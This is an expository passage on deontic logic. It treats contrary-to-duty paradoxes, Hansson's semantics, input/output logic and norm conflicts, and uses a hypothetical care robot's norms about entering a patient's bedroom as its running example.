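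A program that only tests for violations avoids the problem. The robot violates "post or burn" only if it neither posts nor burns the letter, and in that case it also violates "post". If it burns the letter, it still fails the test because it has not posted it. The same reasoning applies to any consequence q of an obligatory p, because if q is false, p is false too. Derived obligations therefore never turn a compliant outcome into a violation, and the program can ignore them.

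Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, draws a related distinction for commands. You obey "Surrender!" if you surrender, but the command is binding if you have a reason to surrender. An inference can preserve obedience without preserving bindingness. Anyone who obeys "Post the letter!" also obeys "Post it or burn it!" Preserving obedience is enough for detecting violations, but choosing a planner's goals requires identifying which commands give it a reason to act.

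Abrahams and Kimbrough build the test into their logic by giving each obligation a name and attaching violations to that name. Failing to post the letter violates the original obligation, and no separate obligation to post or burn it arises. They also describe a case where the test fails: John posts the letter, as the obligation literally required, and then burns the mailbox. To count this as a violation, they add that the recipient is supposed to receive the letter and that nobody may interfere with this.

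Testing for violations does not help if the original formula is wrong. Suppose the care robot's designers want it to know about a fall if there is one, but they leave out the condition and write O K f, where f stands for "the patient has fallen". If the patient has not fallen, the checker reports a violation, because the robot cannot know about a fall that has not happened. A planner using the same formula has a worse problem, since it can reach its goal only if the patient falls.

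## Obligations that arise when another has been violated

Designers have to decide what a machine should do after something has gone wrong. A car's doors ought to be closed while someone is driving it. The warning light ought to be off if the doors are closed and on if they are open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses this example to show that a contrary-to-duty obligation need not involve any particular person's action.

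The care robot's third norm, to announce itself if it enters uninvited, is of the same kind. Under the test in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, a conditional obligation is contrary to the duty O q if its condition is inconsistent with q. Norm 3 applies when the robot enters uninvited, which is inconsistent with norm 1's duty to stay out, so norm 3 is contrary to that duty.

### Chisholm's four sentences

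In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that SDL cannot represent adequately:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Sentence 1 is then O g and sentence 4 is not-g. In sentences 2 and 3, O can govern either the whole conditional or only its second half, which gives four possible translations:

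| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | not-g → O not-t | contradiction |
| g → O t | not-g → O not-t | 4 implies 2 |
| O(g → t) | O(not-g → not-t) | 1 implies 3 |
| g → O t | O(not-g → not-t) | 4 implies 2, and 1 implies 3 |

The first translation stays closest to the English. Axiom K yields O t from O g and O(g → t). Modus ponens yields O not-t from not-g and not-g → O not-t. The no-conflict axiom rules out having both O t and O not-t, so the translation is inconsistent.

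The other translations are consistent but contain redundant sentences. SDL's material conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so not-g implies both g → O t and g → O not-t. Similarly, O g implies both O(not-g → not-t) and O(not-g → t) by closure. The redundant sentences are therefore useless as advice, since the opposite advice follows from the same premises.

### The robot after it has entered

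The same thing happens to the care robot. Let e stand for "the robot enters uninvited" and a for "the robot announces itself".

1. Norm 1: O not-e.
2. Norm 2: O(not-e → not-a).
3. Norm 3: e → O a.
4. The robot has entered: e.
5. From 1 and 2, by K: O not-a.
6. From 3 and 4, by modus ponens: O a.

Without line 4 there is no contradiction, so a designer who tests the norms only on nights when the robot behaves well will find nothing wrong with them. The contradiction appears once the robot has misbehaved and needs norm 3. A theorem prover that uses SDL can then prove that every action is obligatory.

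As with the fallen patient, dropping the no-conflict axiom would not help. Dropping norm 2 removes the contradiction, but lines 1 and 6 still combine into O(not-e and a), so the robot ought both to stay out and to announce itself. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named such results the pragmatic oddity. Promises give an even odder result, since SDL implies that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologise for breaking it.

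### Gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle needs even fewer norms. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and m for "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. O not-k.
2. k → O m.
3. Smith kills Jones: k.
4. From 2 and 3: O m.
5. Killing gently is killing, so m → k is a logical truth, and closure gives O k.

Smith therefore ought to kill Jones, which contradicts line 1. A rule that the robot ought to enter slowly if it enters uninvited would cause the same problem.

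The best-known reply, *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1985), concerns the scope of "ought". On this view, the second rule means that if there is a killing, that event ought to be gentle, not that Smith ought to carry out a gentle killing. The killing is outside the scope of "ought", and "that event is gentle" does not imply that anyone kills anyone, so closure does not yield an obligation to kill.

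The reply works for "gently" because the word describes how the killing is done. It does not help with Chisholm's sentences, because telling the neighbours something is not a way of staying at home.

One can also widen the scope of "ought" to cover the whole conditional. *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (Robinson, 2010) states the second rule as O(k → m), so line 4 no longer follows. But O not-k already implies O(k → m), and it equally implies, read the same way, that if Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it brutally.

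Giving up closure would block line 5, but in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot want to keep closure so that a ban on killing still covers strangling.

### Two kinds of detachment

Most logicians concluded from Chisholm's puzzle that conditional obligation needs its own notation, O(q | p), for "given p, it is obligatory that q". They disagreed about how to get from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one. There are two candidate rules:

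- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O p and O(q | p), infer O q.

Deontic and factual detachment are each plausible, but using both without restriction brings back the contradiction. Jones ought to go, and if he goes, he ought to tell the neighbours, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell them. But he is not going, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell them.

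Supporters of factual detachment read O(q | p) as a conditional whose second half is an ordinary obligation. They replace the material conditional with a stronger one, usually of the kind that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed for sentences like "if it were raining, the match would be off". These supporters think Chisholm's second sentence states what Jones should do in ideal circumstances. His circumstances are not ideal, and telling the neighbours that he is coming would only mislead them.

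Supporters of deontic detachment answer that Jones cannot escape one duty by neglecting another. If he must go, and must tell the neighbours if he goes, then he must tell them. Staying at home does not cancel either duty. They treat O(q | p) as a single expression rather than as "if p, then O(q)", just as the probability of q given p is not the probability of q with an "if" in front.

Gentle murder is a difficult case for the first camp. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother next week but could easily refrain. By factual detachment, he is already obliged to kill her gently. The second camp has to explain what use a conditional obligation is if no one can ever infer what to do from knowing that its condition is true. Loewer and Belzer (1983) concluded in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each kind of operator captures only part of what "ought" means.

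### Ranking worlds below the best

In 1969, Bengt Hansson gave the second camp its standard semantics, which uses the lower-ranked worlds that SDL ignores. O(q | p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds among those where p is true. The unconditional O q is defined as O(q | T), where T is any tautology, so it depends on the best worlds overall, as in SDL. Logics that use such conditional operators are called dyadic.

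For the care robot, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | What the robot does | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays out, keeps silent | none |
| 2 | enters uninvited, announces itself | norm 1 |
| 3 | enters uninvited, keeps silent | norms 1 and 3 |

The robot stays out in the best worlds, so O not-e is true. In the best worlds where it stays out, it does not announce itself, so O(not-a | not-e) is true. In the best worlds where it enters, it announces itself, so O(a | e) is true. These three norms can all be true together, and they remain true even if the robot has entered without announcing itself.

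The table leaves out worlds where the robot stays out but announces itself, waking the patient. These violate norm 2, so they rank below the top, but the norms do not settle whether they are better or worse than the worlds at rank 2. If they are worse, then the best worlds where the robot announces itself are ones where it enters, so given that it announces itself, it ought to enter. Whoever writes the ranking has to decide such questions.

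Lennart Åqvist axiomatized logics of this kind in three systems of increasing strength. System E puts no conditions on the ranking. F adds the limit assumption that there are best p-worlds whenever p is possible. G adds to F the conditions that the ranked version of SDL puts on the ranking, including that any two worlds are comparable. In G, an obligation carries over to any permitted condition. If the robot ought to stay out and may recharge, then it ought to stay out given that it recharges. E and F do not guarantee this. None of the three carries an obligation over to every forbidden condition, so the duty to keep silent may lapse once the robot has entered.

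Hansson's clause makes deontic detachment valid. If p is true in all the best worlds, then the best p-worlds are the best worlds, so whatever is true in all the best p-worlds is obligatory. Factual detachment fails because the actual world may not be one of the best. In this logic, a robot standing in the bedroom therefore still has an unconditional duty to keep silent, O not-a, and no unconditional duty to announce itself.

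Hansson's semantics can also treat conflicting rules as consistent. Prakken and Sergot imagine rules for a holiday cottage: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a warning sign, and there must be no warning sign. The authorities add that none of the rules has exceptions. On a natural reading, the rules are inconsistent if a dog is possible, because a guest who brings one cannot satisfy both rules about signs. Yet they are consistent in Hansson's semantics, because the best worlds have neither a dog nor a sign, and the best worlds with a dog have a sign. An automatic consistency check based on this logic would therefore pass a rulebook with a serious mistake.

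Prakken and Sergot wanted the worlds that follow a violation to resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible, apart from the violation. They found that conditions on the ranking were not enough.

### When it is too late to comply

Many in the second camp accept a restricted form of factual detachment, which requires p to be settled as well as true. They infer O q from "it is settled that p" and O(q | p). For example, if you broke a promise yesterday, nothing can change that now, so you ought to apologise. If you only intend to break one tomorrow, you can still keep it, so you have no duty to apologise yet. The restriction also blocks the conclusion that Doe's mother ought to be killed, since Doe can still refrain from killing her.

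However, the original duty disappears once its violation is settled. In Hansson's semantics, O(p | p) is true for any possible p, since p is true in all the best p-worlds. If it is settled that the robot has entered, restricted detachment therefore gives O e as well as O a, and O not-e is no longer true. Prakken and Sergot accept this because they hold that there can be no obligation to do what has become impossible.

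Temporal logics preserve the record of the violation by attaching a time to each obligation. They represent the possible courses of events as a tree that branches towards the future. Something is settled at a given moment if it holds on every branch still open. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday you ought to help on Friday, and you ought not to apologise on Saturday. If Friday passes and you have not helped, you then ought to apologise on Saturday. The two obligations about apologising never hold at the same time, and it remains true that on Monday you had a duty you later violated.

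This does not work if the new duty applies at the same time as the violation. An example is the first two cottage rules plus a third, that if there is no dog there must be no sign, in a case where there is a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a temporal logic that treats the present as settled. In that logic, the dog creates a duty to have a sign, while deontic detachment creates a duty not to have one, so the contradiction returns. In a logic by Job van Eck, the present is not yet settled, so the rules are consistent, but a dog does not create a duty to have a sign.

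The care robot could fall under either description, depending on what norm 1 forbids. If it forbids entering the bedroom, the violation is settled once the robot has entered, because the entry cannot be undone. If it forbids being in the bedroom, the case is like that of the dog, because the robot can still leave.

Another difficulty arises even when there is a gap. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and later pay their taxes. If they miss the party, the futures that were best beforehand are no longer possible, and the logic needs a new set of best futures. These should obviously be futures in which the person pays their taxes, but nothing in the temporal logics guarantees that.

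### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish actual obligations from ideal ones. They derive actual obligations from facts that are fixed given what people have decided to do, and ideal obligations from facts that would be fixed whatever people decided. In each case, it must still be possible both to meet the obligation and to violate it.

This approach handles the dog example. Suppose the owner has firmly decided to keep the dog, though they could give it away. Ideally there ought to be no dog and no sign, but actually there ought to be a sign. The two obligations are expressed with different operators, so they do not contradict each other.

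It is harder to handle someone who has decided to break a promise but has not yet broken it. If you decide on Monday not to help your friend on Friday, your actual obligation is already to apologise, and your duty to help is only ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of an obligation, since you can still change your mind. The objection is especially serious for robots, because a planner that has committed to entering the bedroom would treat its entry as fixed and plan only how to announce itself.

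Carmo and Jones revised their axioms several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the latest version still has an unwanted consequence. James is taking an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F:

1. Given that he gets A or B, it ought to be A. Given that he gets C or D, it ought to be C.
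2. Only the part of an obligation that is compatible with the condition matters. So in both cases, the grade ought to be "A or C".
3. What is obligatory under each of two conditions is obligatory under their disjunction. So given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. An obligation survives under any narrower condition that leaves it possible. So given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
5. A is now excluded, so given B, C or D, it ought to be C.

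James ought to get a C although a B is available and better. Hansson's semantics blocks step 4 because the best of the remaining worlds are those where James gets a B, and "A or C" is false in them.

Kjos-Hanssen proved that each finite model of the strongest version of the 1997 system contains at most one forbidden world, and that the only substantial obligation is to avoid it. These models therefore cannot represent the care robot's situation, which requires at least two forbidden worlds, one where the robot announces itself after entering and one where it does not.

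### Rules and judgements

Linguists and philosophers of language now usually analyse "ought" by ranking worlds, an approach known as ordering semantics. Many of them believed that this had disposed of Chisholm's puzzle. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that it has not, because his sentences fit three different situations:

- Jones is out of town but can still catch a train. He ought to go, and he ought to tell the neighbours that he is coming.
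- He has missed the last train, and helping would only have been a good thing to do. It is no longer true that he ought to go, and he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He has missed the last train, and helping was his duty, perhaps because he is a firefighter. He ought not to tell them he is coming, but he still has the duty, which he has violated.

Only the third involves a contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation in force. According to Won, an adequate account of it must meet three requirements: the original duty still holds although Jones violates it, the new obligation follows from the facts, and the two do not conflict. Won calls the problem of meeting all three the CTD Trilemma.

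Ordering semantics can meet any two of the three requirements. If the actual world need not be among the best, Jones can violate his duty, but his new obligation not to tell does not follow from the facts. Requiring the actual world to be among the best makes the new obligation follow, but then nobody can ever violate a duty. If one simply adds the new obligation to the old one, Jones goes without telling anyone in the best worlds, which contradicts Chisholm's second sentence.

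Won's solution is to distinguish two uses of "ought". It can express a normative rule, which ranks possible worlds and stays in force when someone breaks it, or a normative judgement, which picks out the best worlds that the facts leave open. For the care robot, the three norms give the ranking in the table. Once the robot has entered, the top-ranked worlds are no longer possible, and the best remaining worlds are those where it announces itself. The normative judgement is therefore that the robot ought to announce itself, though norm 1 is still in force and the robot has violated it.

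The Internet Encyclopedia's objection to Carmo and Jones, that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way, could also be raised against Won. Rossi and Sprenger (2025) keep a single "ought" and have the if-clause restrict the worlds it covers. But a designer can give rules and judgements different symbols without settling what the English word means. It is harder to decide which facts may eliminate worlds. If the robot's prediction that it will enter is enough to eliminate the worlds where it stays out, it will conclude that it ought to announce itself when it could still stay out, as in Doe's situation.

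Keeping the broken rule in force also matters for holding the machine's owner responsible. Prakken and Sergot compare three more cottage rules: there must be no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. A seaside owner with a fence has broken no rule, because the third rule is an exception to the first. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the second rule but still owes the fine for breaking the first.

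The care robot's norms 3 and 4 differ in the same way. A robot that enters because the patient has fallen is justified, but one that enters for no reason has broken norm 1 even if it announces itself. Hansson's notation gives both norms the same form, O(q | p), so the formula alone does not show which is the exception. Some defeasible logics mark the difference by listing an obligation together with the duties that repair its violation, and other systems filter the output of norms for consistency with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to represent norms as constraints that a program can pre-empt, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction. Whichever method the designer chooses, the robot's log should still record the unjustified entry as a violation, even if the robot announced itself.

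## Norms as rules that are neither true nor false

The logics described so far treat "the robot ought not to enter uninvited" as a sentence that is true at some worlds and false at others. Many philosophers deny that norms can be true or false, because a norm such as "Knock before you enter!" does not describe anything. People can still obey or break a norm, or judge it by another norm, as when someone calls a law immoral.

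### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that, on this view, it is hard to see how there could be a logic of norms. Brożek and Wszołek (2002) set out the dilemma as four claims:

1. Only sentences that are true or false can be part of a logically correct inference.
2. Norms are neither true nor false.
3. So norms cannot be part of a logically correct inference.
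4. Some inferences with norms are logically correct.

Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2 but contradicts claim 4. Claim 1 rests on the usual definition of validity, on which an inference is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Claim 4 rests on examples. For instance, "Announce yourself in every room you enter!" and "You are entering the bedroom" seem to imply "Announce yourself in the bedroom!"

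One can reject claim 2 by adopting a less demanding notion of truth. *A Minimalist Solution to Jørgensen's Dilemma* (Volpe 1999) starts from Paul Horwich's view that sentences of the form "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" implicitly define our notion of truth. On that view, anyone who accepts that robots ought to knock can also accept that it is true that robots ought to knock. This works better for "ought" sentences than for commands, since "it is true that knock!" is ungrammatical.

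Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino rejected claim 1 instead. As *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) explains, they took the notion of consequence as basic and denied that logic has to explain it in terms of truth. Some other standard then has to distinguish good rules of inference from bad ones, such as Mally's, which made everything true obligatory. Vranas's distinction between preserving obedience and preserving bindingness suggests two standards that could replace truth.

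The most common reply separates norms from statements about norms. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" creates a norm by granting permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports the local rules, and that report is true or false. Some philosophers think the official also makes a true statement, because granting the permission makes the sentence true. Given this distinction, deontic logic can be a logic of statements about norms, in which O p means that the norms in force require p.

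However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain what it is for a set of norms to require something. If a rulebook requires p and requires q, does it require both together, and if so, why?

### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic is the most influential attempt to reason about norms without treating them as true or false. *Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) introduced it as a family of operations that take facts as input and give obligations as output. A norm is a pair (p, q), where p is its condition and q is its content. The pair means "given p, it ought to be that q", but it is not a formula, so it has no negation and no truth value. The statement that a given set of norms, applied to given facts, yields q can be true or false, and it replaces the formula O q in this logic.

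*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) compares logic to a "secretarial assistant". Logic prepares the facts before they go in and unpacks the obligations that come out, but it does not determine the norms.

Let N be a set of norms and A a set of facts. Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in ordinary logic, and N(A) is the set of contents of all norms in N whose conditions are in A. The simplest operation, simple-minded output, is:

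out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

We first work out what follows from the facts, then collect the contents of the norms whose conditions are now met, and work out what follows from those contents.

The care robot's norms become four pairs. As before, e stands for "the robot enters uninvited", a for "the robot announces itself", f for "the patient has fallen" and T for any tautology:

1. (T, not-e)
2. (not-e, not-a)
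3. (e, a)
4. (f, e)

Norm 1 always applies because its condition is a tautology, which follows from any facts. Norm 4 has e as its content because a patient who cannot call out cannot invite the robot in.

On a quiet night, before the robot has done anything, simple-minded output gives not-e, so the robot ought to stay out. It does not give not-a, because norm 2 applies only if the robot stays out, and so far the robot is only obliged to do so.

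### Reusing output and reasoning by cases

Reusable output, out3, adds the content of each applicable norm to the facts, then checks whether more norms apply, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Formally, out3(N, A) contains whatever is in Cn(N(B)) for every set B that includes A and N(B) and is closed under ordinary consequence. On the quiet night, norm 1 supplies not-e, which triggers norm 2, so the robot ought not to announce itself. This is a form of deontic detachment, whereas simple-minded output allows only factual detachment.

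Basic output, out2, allows reasoning by cases. Its output is whatever is obligatory under every complete way of filling in the facts. Formally, out2(N, A) contains the formulas that are in Cn(N(V)) for every complete set V that includes A. A set is complete if it contains every formula, or if it is consistent and, for each formula, contains either that formula or its negation. The fourth operation, out4, combines both features by using only the complete sets V that also include N(V).

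The following example distinguishes all four. It omits norm 4 and adds two norms: if a door is open at night, the robot ought to message the nurse, and if a window is open, the robot ought to message the nurse. A draught sensor shows that a door or a window is open, but not which.

| Operation | Reuses output | Reasons by cases | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| out1 | no | no | stay out |
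| out2 | no | yes | stay out, message the nurse |
| out3 | yes | no | stay out, not announce itself |
| out4 | yes | yes | stay out, not announce itself, message the nurse |

Here out4 seems to give the best answer, but both of its extra features are disputable. Reusing output means treating duties as if the robot will fulfil them, which is what supporters of factual detachment objected to in Jones's case. Reasoning by cases can go wrong when the robot does not know which case it is in. Suppose the patient has swallowed one of two medicines. The robot ought to give each medicine's antidote if the patient took that medicine, but the wrong antidote is lethal. Basic output implies that the robot ought to give one antidote or the other, when it should probably give neither and call a doctor. (The miners paradox, a much-discussed puzzle about obligations that depend on knowledge, has a similar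 structure.) A designer could avoid the problem by making each norm apply only if the robot knows that the patient took that medicine.

None of the four operations automatically copies facts into the output, so they avoid Hansson's O(p | p). Adding the pair (p, p) for every p allows copying, but it reduces out2 and out4 to ordinary logic, with each norm read as "if p then q". If a robot then broke norm 1, the whole theory would become contradictory.

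The pairs leave some old puzzles unsolved. The last step of each operation adds everything that follows from the norms' contents, so a norm to post the letter still yields "post it or burn it".

### When the robot has broken a norm

Suppose the robot has entered the bedroom, so the facts are e. Simple-minded output gives both not-e and a, which produces the pragmatic oddity that the robot ought to stay out and announce itself. Reusable output is worse because it adds not-e to facts that already include e, and this contradiction makes everything obligatory.

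Makinson and van der Torre's remedy, in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), is to leave out just enough norms to remove the clash. It has three steps:

1. Choose what the output must be consistent with, usually the facts A.
2. Find every subset of N whose output meets this constraint and to which no discarded norm can return without breaking it. These subsets form the maxfamily.
3. Compute the output of each subset.

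With e as the fact, every subset that contains norm 1 gives not-e and fails. A single largest subset passes, containing norms 2, 3 and 4. Norm 3 applies, so the robot ought to announce itself under both simple-minded and reusable output. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, applies the same procedure to Chisholm's puzzle. Reusable output is contradictory there until the constraint is added, and the result is then that Jones, who is not going, ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

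Steen adds that the constrained output omits violated obligations even though they are, in principle, still in force. The robot's log can still include them. Norm 1 is still in the rulebook, its condition holds and its content is false, so a program that checks each norm against the facts will find the violation.

Requiring consistency with the facts assumes that the facts are settled. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this to Hansson's view that nobody can undo what has already occurred, together with the principle that "ought" implies "can". A designer who reads norm 1 as a ban on being in the bedroom might want to keep it while the robot can still leave. Makinson and van der Torre raise this doubt themselves and suggest that one should perhaps cut norms when the conflicting fact is unalterable, but not when it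 can still be changed.

### When norms clash with each other

The filter also applies when the patient has fallen and the robot is still outside. Norms 1 and 4 require opposite things, so there are two largest consistent subsets, one without norm 4 and one without norm 1. Under simple-minded output, the first subset requires the robot to stay out and the second requires it to enter.

Two standard methods combine such results. Credulous output includes anything that at least one subset yields, so the robot ought to enter and also ought to stay out. Skeptical output includes only what every subset yields, so the robot has no duty either way. With reusable output, the skeptical method adds only that the robot ought to announce itself if and only if it enters. Directing the robot to help the patient requires a ranking of the norms, which neither method uses.

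Skeptical output can also lose obligations that seem safe. Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, discuss three rules for a dinner party. If Alice is invited, Bob must be; if Bob is invited, Carol must be; and if Carol is invited, Alice must not be. Alice is invited. Under reusable output, dropping any one rule removes the clash, so there are three largest subsets. Dropping the last rule gives duties to invite Bob and Carol, but dropping the first leaves no rule that applies to Alice's invitation. So although the method keeps as many norms as possible, its skeptical output contains no duty to invite anyone else.

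The results also depend on how the rules are written. In an example from Makinson and van der Torre, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. When there is a dog, constrained output discards the first rule and requires a fence and a sign. The result changes if the first rule is split into "no fence" and "no dog", which together mean the same thing. "No fence" is compatible with the dog but not with the second rule, so there are two largest compatible subsets of the rules, and the skeptical output requires a sign only if there is a fence.

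Leaving rules unsplit also has a drawback. If "neither a fence nor a dog" is the only rule, getting a dog removes the whole rule, and the owner may then build a fence. Splitting the rule in two would keep the ban on fences. Makinson and van der Torre considered splitting every rule in advance but thought it looked "suspiciously like hacking". Because the result depends on wording, two engineers could encode the same English instruction for a robot in equivalent ways and get different behaviour.

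### Gaps in a rulebook

Unlike SDL, input/output logic can represent a question that the rules leave open, because it lists permissions as separate pairs. Besides weak permission, it has positive permission, which covers whatever follows from the code together with a listed permission. An act is a gap if the code neither requires nor forbids it and no positive permission covers it.

The care robot's recharging is such a gap. A designer can close it by adding the permission (T, r), where r stands for "the robot recharges". Until then, a program can report that the rules do not cover recharging, and the robot can ask someone. Besides input/output logic, an extension of SDL described in the Stanford Encyclopedia can also represent gaps. It has an operator for "according to the normative system", which can express that the system classifies p as obligatory, optional or forbidden without settling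 which.

Sun and Robaldo distinguish two kinds of positive permission. Static permission applies the listed permissions one at a time so, as the etiquette example requires, a guest who may eat and may talk does not automatically have permission to do both at once. Dynamic permission covers whatever a lawmaker could not forbid without making the code inconsistent. Suppose people over 18 may vote. Having a salary does not imply being over 18, so it does not give static permission to vote. But banning people with a salary from voting would conflict with the existing permission for those who are over 18, so people with a salary have dynamic permission to vote.

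This separation of norms from reasoning suits legal codes because lawmakers add and repeal articles without changing the rules of inference. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre proposed input/output logic for legal reasoning in 2004. Steen reports that DAPRECO, a legal knowledge base, uses a version of it to encode much of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

### Costs and limits

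Checking whether a formula is in the unconstrained output is coNP-complete, which means it is about as hard as checking whether a formula of ordinary logic is a tautology. Sun and Robaldo proved this for out1, out2 and out4, and Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023) proved it for out3 in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*.

Constrained output is harder to compute. A set of 40 norms has more than a trillion subsets. A good program will not examine them all, but Sun and Robaldo proved that both credulous and skeptical output belong to a higher complexity class, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They do not find this alarming, since reasoning in ordinary modal logic is at least as hard. A large legal code with many conflicts might still be difficult to process, though four norms for a care robot would not be.

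Explanation is a more immediate problem for robots. According to Steen, constrained input/output logic has no known proof theory, or set of rules for deriving its results step by step. It therefore cannot yet produce the readable proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted. A program that uses constrained output can list the norms it kept and discarded, but an overseer would also have to trust that it found every largest subset.

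Input/output logic also has difficulty with obligations that appear inside larger statements. The condition and content of each pair are ordinary formulas without O, so a pair cannot directly express "if the robot ought to enter, the visitor ought to move aside". A designer can use "the patient has fallen" as the condition instead, but then has to revise the pair whenever the robot acquires another reason to enter. It is also unclear how to combine the pairs with logics of knowledge and agency, which can place operators such as "the nurse believes that" in front of an obligation.

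Some logicians would change the operations. Under all four operations, a norm that applies in some circumstances also applies in any more specific ones, which is why norm 1 still forbids entry after the patient has fallen. Makinson and van der Torre thought dropping this principle would be too drastic, since a ban on entering uninvited should also apply on a Tuesday. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* replaces the principle in simple-minded output with a form of rational monotony, a more restricted principle for carrying obligations over to more specific circumstances.

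## Exceptions and conflicts between norms

Suppose the care robot has entered the bedroom uninvited, which norm 1 forbids. Whether it did anything wrong depends on the rest of the story:

- Violation: nobody had fallen. Norm 1 applied and the robot broke it.
- Exception: the patient had fallen, and the designers had ranked norm 4, which requires the robot to enter after a fall, above norm 1. Norm 1 gave way, so the robot broke no duty.
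- Unresolved conflict: the patient had fallen, but nobody had ranked the two norms. Whatever the robot did, it would have gone against one of them.

People face unresolved conflicts too. In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who felt bound both to join the Free French forces in England and to stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Neither duty obviously outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. If you have a lunch appointment and your child starts choking, your duties conflict, but you are not in a dilemma because helping your child overrides keeping the appointment.

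### Exceptions mistaken for violations

Hansson's ranking of worlds treats exceptions as violations. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, discusses an example by the philosopher John Horty: you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In Hansson's semantics, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everyone does in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, and it follows that you ought not to be served any. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

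By the same reasoning, norms 1 and 4 imply that the patient ought not to fall. This conclusion sounds sensible only by coincidence. If norm 4 required the robot to enter at eight o'clock with the patient's medicine, the two norms would imply that it ought never to be eight o'clock.

Constrained input/output logic makes the opposite mistake of letting a norm lapse whenever someone breaks it. Parent tries to avoid both mistakes by ranking worlds twice, once by how ideal they are and once by how normal they are. In the first ranking, a world does not count as violating a general norm if it complies with a more specific norm that overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating something else with a fork, even if it is less normal.

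### When neither norm gives way

SDL cannot consistently describe the unresolved conflict. Norm 4 gives O e and norm 1 gives O not-e, where e again stands for "the robot enters uninvited". The no-conflict axiom rules out having both obligations, so they produce a contradiction, from which SDL can prove any sentence.

The case of Sartre's student is slightly different. "He joins" and "he stays" are logically consistent, and he cannot do both only because he cannot be in two places at once. SDL therefore accepts both duties and combines them into a duty to join and stay. Adding the principle that "ought" implies "can" produces a contradiction.

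In 1973 Bas van Fraassen suggested allowing obligations to conflict and restricting aggregation, so that O p and O q yield O(p and q) only if p and q are consistent with each other. O p and O not-p could then both hold without producing a duty to do the impossible.

Some restricted form of aggregation seems necessary. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, imagine a country whose citizens must either join the military or perform alternative service. Smith, a citizen, has a pacifist religion that requires her not to join the military. She ought to perform alternative service, but this follows only from the two duties together.

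However, van Fraassen's restriction is too weak if obligations are still closed under consequence. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink (O d) and also ought not to (O not-d).

1. By closure, O d gives O(d or c), where c stands for "you throw Sam into a canal".
2. "d or c" is consistent with not-d, so the restricted rule gives O((d or c) and not-d).
3. That implies c, so closure gives O c.

You therefore ought to throw Sam into a canal. The same steps imply that you ought to do anything else compatible with not meeting Sam.

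Smith's case has the same logical form, but her country's law really did offer two options, whereas closure added the canal to a plain duty to meet Sam. Van Fraassen saw the difficulty and, in a passage that *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* quotes, wondered whether a logic of ought-statements could avoid it or whether one needs a language for talking about the imperatives themselves. The paper solves the problem by fixing the order of the steps. One first combines the original duties and then derives their consequences, which one may not combine again. Smith's duty still follows and the duty involving the canal does not, but the logic needs two obligation operators, one for each phase.

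Another approach, adaptive logic, suspends a principle of SDL only for the obligations that are in conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. This person also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if they visit him. Adaptive logics can still prove the duty to deliver the letter, whereas logics that give up aggregation or closure altogether cannot, even though the promises about Jones have nothing to do with it.

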